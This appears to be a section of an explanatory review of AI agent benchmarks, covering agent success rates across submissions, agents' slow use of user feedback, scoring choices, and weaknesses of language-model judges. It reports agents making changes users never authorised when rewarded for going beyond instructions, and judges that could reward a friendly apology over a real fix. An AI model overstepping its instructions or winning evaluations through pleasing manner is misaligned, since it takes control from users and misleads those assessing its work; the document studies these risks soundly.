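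| Agent | First submission | Fourth submission | Full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 69.4% / 28.1% | 84.1% / 62.5% | 94.1% / 81.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% / 21.9% | 84.7% / 59.4% | 92.2% / 75.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 58.4% / 10.9% | 69.4% / 31.3% | 93.1% / 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 55.3% / 18.8% | 67.8% / 45.3% | 94.4% / 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.8% / 10.9% | 61.9% / 29.7% | 88.8% / 64.1% |

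GLM-5.3-Flash met slightly more requirements than MiMo-v2.6-Flash but completed far fewer tasks. A team that plans to finish the work itself might prefer GLM, while a user who needs a working result would prefer MiMo.

The agents were often slow to use feedback. Together, the eight strongest models fixed 45% of reported faults at the next submission and another 15% at the one after, leaving 40% unfixed. Lack of skill explains few of these remaining faults, since the same models met 84% of the requirements involved when the specification stated them. Of 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues read, 21 resembled the forgetful agent. The agent's own test run had revealed the violation, but it never made the necessary edit. In another 11, the agent fixed the case the user had reported but left the underlying rule broken.

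Success@4 also scores a late success the same as an early one. An agent that prevents double charges only on its fourth submission gets full credit, even though each of the first three might have charged real customers twice. Success@1 is the better guide when a mistake would reach customers, while Success@4 is more useful if someone tests each version first.

Grading by the intended outcome also rewards agents for going beyond their instructions. Liu and colleagues compared agents told to follow the instruction literally with agents told to treat it as evidence of what the task required. The share of requirements met on the first submission was 16 to 34 percentage points higher in the second group. Going beyond the instructions is desirable when the danger is clear from the logs, but the same habit could lead an agent to make changes the user never authorised.

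### How far to trust a model as judge

Programs can check all the requirements in Liu and colleagues' tasks, but they can't check whether a report is accurate and complete, so benchmarks often use a language model for that. In EA-Bench, GPT-5.5 played the user, judged the documents and was one of the agents under test. It came a distant second on the Hard tasks, where documents matter most. A judge from another company would be a useful check on these results.

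A judge can also overrate an agent on one question and underrate it on another. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the people who had talked to it did, by 55% of the rating scale, but rated task completion slightly lower than they did. If such a judge gives only an overall rating, it could reward an agent for a friendly apology and miss that the agent had fixed the problem.

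Small judging errors add up when an attempt must pass every checkpoint. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of four checkpoints, and its errors are independent, it will pass a perfect attempt only 81% of the time. High overall agreement with people can also hide poor judgment of partial recoveries. If 10% of attempts are partial recoveries, and the judge gets half of those wrong but everything else right, its overall agreement is still 95%. iPrefBench's judge agreed with people on 97% of task outcomes, but a test of recovery should report agreement separately for attempts in which the agent made a mistake and tried to fix it.
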